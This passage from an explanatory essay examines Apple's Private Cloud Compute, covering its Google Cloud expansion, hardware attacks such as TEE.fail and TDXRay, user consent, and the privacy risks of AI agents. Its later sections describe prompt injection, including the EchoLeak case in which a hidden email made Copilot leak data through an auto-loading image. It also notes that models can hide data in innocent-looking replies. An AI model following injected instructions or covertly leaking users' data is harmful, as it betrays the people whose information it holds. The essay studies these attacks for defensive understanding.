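The expansion of June 2026 made PCC less dependent on Apple's hardware but involved three more companies. Apple now sends its most demanding work to Google Cloud, including complex reasoning and tasks where the model uses other software, while continuing to run its own nodes. On the new nodes, Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory, and NVIDIA's equivalent protects the GPU. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's Titan chip checks the hardware and the start-up process. They also say that Apple and Google built the software underneath the virtual machines as open source, which is more than Apple has done for its own nodes.

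Apple added two safeguards against a dishonest or compromised supplier. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, though it has not said that the public can read the ledger. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) points out that breaking one company's hardware is not enough to forge the attestation.

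This makes a false attestation much harder to produce, but it also gives attackers more places to look for a leak. If each company's hardware independently has a 2% chance of a serious flaw (again, an invented number), an attacker who needs to break two roots of trust succeeds only 0.04% of the time. But the request passes in readable form through both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and a leak in either one exposes it. The chance of at least one leak is about 4%, compared with 2% for a system from a single maker.

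The flaws may not be independent, either. In October 2025, researchers released TEE.fail, an attack on the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how an attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. The attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel, after which the attack takes about three minutes. According to Unmitigated Risk, the device costs $1,000 and can extract attestation keys from Intel's TDX. With such a key, an attacker could sign a false attestation. Apple's chips usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for such a device.

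A second attack, TDXRay, may be more worrying for an AI service because it recovers prompts word for word. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google demonstrated it on encrypted TDX virtual machines, without breaking any encryption. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of it in a table. The researchers worked out the words by watching which parts of the processor's cache these lookups used.

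Nobody appears to have published a test of TEE.fail or TDXRay on PCC. An April 2026 Unmitigated Risk essay praised PCC and listed both attacks, but it predates the move to Google. In June, industry analyst Dawson (2026) warned in *Apple and NVIDIA Partner on Apple’s Third Generation of Private Cloud Compute* that confidential computing protections like Intel's and NVIDIA's remain open to side-channel attacks and to physical ones such as extracting data from memory chips. She did not mention TEE.fail or TDXRay. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that attacks of this kind do not refute PCC's approach.

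Apple seems to have had such attacks in mind. It says it does not rely on Intel's and NVIDIA's protections alone. It also requires the software outside the virtual machine to pass inspection and attestation, so an attacker would first need to get spying software past those checks. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that has no direct contact with outside requests. These measures should make TDXRay much harder to carry out. They are less reassuring against someone who can open the server, and Apple did not mention component imaging or tamper switches for Google's machines in its announcement.

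The blog flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objected that Apple had repeated its old privacy promise for hardware that lacked Apple's Secure Enclave, and had launched the service before all the protections were in place. Apple had acknowledged the missing protections and promised to add them over the summer. The post also made a useful comparison with WhatsApp, where Trail of Bits audited a similar system and found eight serious ways to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement of the software. These were mistakes in how WhatsApp had built and deployed its system, so secure chips from several companies would not have prevented them.

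InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. Google could not hand over the contents of requests, because the design gives its staff no way to read them. But it could let investigators into the building, where an attack like TEE.fail becomes possible. Target diffusion would still make it hard for them to find a particular person's requests. A government that wanted to get around the whole system would do better to pressure Apple, which still decides what software its devices will trust.

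## Consent, AI agents and the limits of private inference

Some objections to PCC would remain even if every chip, certificate and log entry were sound. Green raised two on the day of the announcement. As far as he could tell, Apple had no plans to tell users when their data left the phone. Users would not opt in; it would "just happen." He also feared that a cloud that seemed safe would tempt Apple to send tasks there instead of making them work on the phone.

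### Notice and choice

Green was partly wrong about opting in. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell noted in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) that Apple Intelligence was off until the user switched it on. By default, Siri also asked before sending anything to ChatGPT. But users opted in to Apple Intelligence as a whole, and Apple's documents did not make clear whether users would learn which requests went to PCC or whether they could restrict processing to their devices.

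Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software for *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*. They found that a background process on the device decides whether to use PCC and does not tell the user, and that no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. They also checked which features used PCC on macOS 15.4.

| Feature | On the device | On PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofreading, rewriting, changing the tone | Summaries, key points, lists, tables, custom instructions |
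| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | Full summaries, suggested replies |
| Images | Generating images and emoji, cleaning up photos | None |

Users could hardly have guessed which tasks ran on their device and which went to a server. A Mac could rewrite a whole letter by itself, but it sent the same letter to a server to turn it into a list. Dittmar and colleagues overstate the data sharing when they write that enabling Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC, because their own table has Mail's automatic previews running locally. Still, anyone who asked for a summary of a private email sent that email to a data center without being told.

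Apple's Mac instructions describe a report of the user's past requests, which covers the last 15 minutes by default or seven days if the user chooses. The user has to export it as a JSON file, a format meant mainly for programs. The default period is probably too short for someone who starts to worry the next day. According to heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare*, the report stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. Staff at 9to5Mac also found theirs empty, but thought they had either rarely used the features or used ones that ran locally.

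The report covers requests to PCC and to outside services such as ChatGPT, but Siri also sent data to other Apple servers. Magid's (2025) slides for the Black Hat security conference, *AppleStorm*, list messaging data and the user's active apps among the things one of those servers received. Siri still worked with all traffic to that server blocked, which suggests that it had little need to send the data. This was the older Siri, which Apple has since rebuilt.

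In July 2026, Apple improved its notices in one respect by adding a pop-up for AI features that send data to Google's cloud, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features*.

Refusing Apple Intelligence seems to have become harder. On 14 September 2026 Apple released iOS 27 with the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. The security researcher Will Dormann (2026) found that iOS 27 no longer had a single switch for Apple Intelligence, and that upgrading turned its features back on for people who had disabled them. He had to turn on a set of Screen Time restrictions just to block the writing tools, for example. Hardy (2026), in *How to turn off Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features*, and Shanklin (2026), in *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*, confirm that users can still disable features, and Shanklin thinks they have a lot of control.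 But if Dormann is right, Green's complaint about opting in fits iOS 27 better than it fitted the first version of Apple Intelligence.

Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that users must opt in before Apple can use their data to improve its models.

### Moving work off the phone

The best evidence for Green's prediction about temptation is Image Playground, Apple's image generator. It ran on the device when Dittmar and colleagues tested it, and Magid listed no data that it sent off the device. On its privacy page of 14 September 2026, Apple cites Image Playground as its example of a feature that sends the user's request to PCC.

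Even if Apple simply wanted better pictures than a phone can make, that is the temptation Green had in mind. Without PCC, Apple would have had to accept weaker pictures or send people's descriptions to an ordinary server. It has not moved everything to PCC, and still uses an on-device model to choose which notifications get priority.

For some suggested images, Apple uses a method that exposes less than PCC does. Private information retrieval lets a phone fetch an entry from a database without the server learning which one. In a simple textbook version, the database holds entries d₁ to dₙ and the phone wants dᵢ. The phone sends n encrypted numbers, all of them zero except for a one in position i. With homomorphic encryption, the server multiplies each entry by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

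d₁·E(0) + … + dᵢ·E(1) + … + dₙ·E(0) = E(dᵢ).

The server has to process every entry, because skipping any would reveal that the phone had not requested it. The phone then decrypts the answer. The method can only retrieve existing data, so it cannot replace a model that generates new text or images.

### Encrypted messages

PCC can also receive text that reached the phone under end-to-end encryption, for example when a user asks for a summary of a long iMessage group chat. Knodel and colleagues asked whether AI features like this are compatible with end-to-end encryption. They used a strict definition, under which nobody except the sender and recipients may learn anything about a message, even whether it contains a particular word. A model on the phone meets this standard. A model on a server could meet it with homomorphic encryption, but Zama, a company that develops the technology, put the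 cost at about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model.

In their view, trusted hardware like PCC does not meet the standard because its security depends on chips and chipmakers as well as mathematics. Companies therefore should not replace encryption with trusted hardware and still call the result end-to-end encrypted.

Knodel and colleagues approved of Apple using local models where possible, not training on users' data and leaving Apple Intelligence off by default. But they wanted prominent notices wherever PCC meant that an app no longer met the standard of end-to-end encryption, even for people who kept Apple Intelligence off. Encrypted messaging protects journalists and dissidents partly because so many people use it that it attracts no attention, and this protection weakens if exceptions become routine. Knodel and colleagues were more critical of the ChatGPT option, because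 OpenAI could train on requests from users who had logged in and not changed their settings.

No major messaging app fully meets the strict definition. Many preview linked web pages, for example, which can reveal the link to a third party. Knodel and colleagues accept small exceptions like this if each user can turn them off, but a summary of a whole conversation is not a small exception. They also considered the objection that people can already paste their messages into ChatGPT. They replied that pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in assistant makes disclosure routine and is promoted by the same company that promised not to read the messages.

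Green called the study "fantastic" in Cryptography Engineering in January 2025, though he did not agree with all of its conclusions. He defined end-to-end encryption more narrowly, as protecting a message on its way to the participants' devices but not covering what they do with it afterwards. Under that definition, uploading a decrypted message to a server doesn't break the encryption, just as taking a screenshot of it doesn't.

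A company's promise to its users can go further than the technical guarantee. Apple tells iMessage users that it cannot decrypt their messages. Green imagined an iPhone that received a message securely and then uploaded the text to a different Apple server, which could read it. Apple would still be using end-to-end encryption, but it might not have kept its promise. With PCC, Apple's promise about iMessage now depends partly on whether its server hardware really prevents Apple from reading the text.

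Group chats make consent harder still. Green's example was a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages. The others have not agreed to this and may never find out. Knodel and colleagues recommend a separate opt-in for each AI feature, an equally easy way to withdraw, and periodic renewal. They also list group consent among the things companies must consider. Green, however, expected American companies to bury consent in terms of service that nobody reads, and joked that Europe would get a new kind of cookie banner. He thought people would have few options left if AI became ubiquitous. Dormann's account of iOS 27 is closer to Green's forecast than to the recommendations.

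### Planning a dinner

When a user asks for a summary or a picture, PCC returns the answer to the phone. An AI agent also takes actions, such as searching, booking and sending messages. In *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), also titled *The future of Siri*, Green conceded that PCC probably keeps Apple and Google out of users' data, but argued that this solves only a small part of an agent's privacy problem.

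His example is a business dinner for six. The agent has to do four things:

1. Find out when everyone is free.
2. Choose a kind of restaurant that suits them. One guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn.
3. Search for a restaurant with a free table for six.
4. Book it, mark the calendar and tell the guests.

The first two steps require access to the user's messages, email and notes. PCC can protect this material while the model processes it. The files would be safe with an agent that could only process them, but the agent would be nearly useless, like a human assistant locked in a room with no telephone or internet connection.

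From the third step on, privacy depends on what the agent chooses to disclose. It might search only for restaurants that do not serve Szechuan food, or it might send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model and ask it to choose. Green considers the second design natural and efficient. The agent has read everything, including a conversation about Mike's affair, and could decide that the affair matters for the seating plan.

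Removing the user's name would not make such a query anonymous. If each fact in it were true of half of all people, independently of the others, thirty facts would narrow the world's eight billion people down to about seven.

Green is mainly suspicious of the companies that design agents. Searches based on years of private conversation would be extremely valuable to advertisers, and a company that ran both the agent and the search engine would profit from queries that revealed more than necessary. It could design its agent to send such queries without breaking private inference. Green offers no evidence that any company has done this, and he credits Google with having looked after people's searches reasonably well.

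### Strangers and governments

Strangers can also influence an agent, because it reads what they send. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, in Apple's June 2026 demonstration Siri fetched a football schedule from the internet, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies and drafted an invitation to a group chat.

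Researchers have already shown that such attacks work on commercial products. In 2025 Aim Security found one, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send one email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot followed the instructions and leaked data through an image that loaded automatically, without a click from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known misuse. PCC's attestation would not stop an attack like this, because the server would be running the approved software and the malicious instructions would be in its input.

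Green's third concern is governments. By January 2025 he had been following British and European proposals to scan private messages for grooming, hate speech and other illegal content. Detecting most of this requires software that understands conversations, which companies had resisted building. A general-purpose agent would already have that ability. The police could ask it whether its owner seemed to be cheating on taxes, and might think this respected privacy because no officer would read innocent people's files. Green thought it would matter who may question the model, but not whether it ran on the phone or on trusted hardware.

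In June 2026 he added that Britain can order companies to change their systems, and that Apple is already fighting Britain over other encrypted services. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by companies, so companies could voluntarily program agents to report crimes. Apple itself proposed in 2021 to check users' photos for child abuse material. PCC's transparency log would be of limited help, because Apple might be able to put the new instructions in the phone's software.

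### Replies to Green

The most specific published reply is a comment under Green's post by a reader who disputes his picture of Siri AI. The reader, who had not kept links to the sources, had gathered that the phone coordinates each request, general knowledge comes from an index Apple compiles in advance, and the models cannot access the public internet. The first claim is plausible, because Dittmar and colleagues had found that the earlier software coordinated requests on the device. The other two are harder to reconcile with Apple's privacy page, where Apple says its Search service can "go out to the web" for up-to-date information. If Search mostly consults Apple's own index, fewer outsiders see the queries, but someone still has to receive the booking and the invitations.

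In a Lobsters forum discussion of the Cryptography Engineering post, a commenter who had worked on confidential computing agreed with Green. The commenter also argued that, even with perfect hardware, nobody can guarantee that a model given two people's data and an arbitrary prompt will not leak one person's data to the other. The commenter said that filtering the answers would not help, because whoever writes the prompt can have the model hide information in an innocent-looking reply, and that neither would homomorphic encryption, because it protects the calculation but not the answer.

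In Apple's defense, no developer of a private inference system claims that it solves these problems. Apple's five requirements for PCC cover what happens to data on the server, not whether an assistant uses it wisely. An agent running entirely on a phone would face the same risks once it could search and send messages. Green's argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer a less private server and a better one to distrust advertising that presents Siri AI as private because PCC is.

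Apple has made a similar argument about its competitors. It kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch, saying that EU competition law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data. Scientific American reported that Apple considers its own design safer, but that independent researchers had not yet tested the new Siri in real use.

Users can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can read. Four days after the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published a guide, Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026). If Siri cannot open a user's messages, a stranger's email cannot make it reveal them, but Siri also cannot find the information about Mike's allergy in them.
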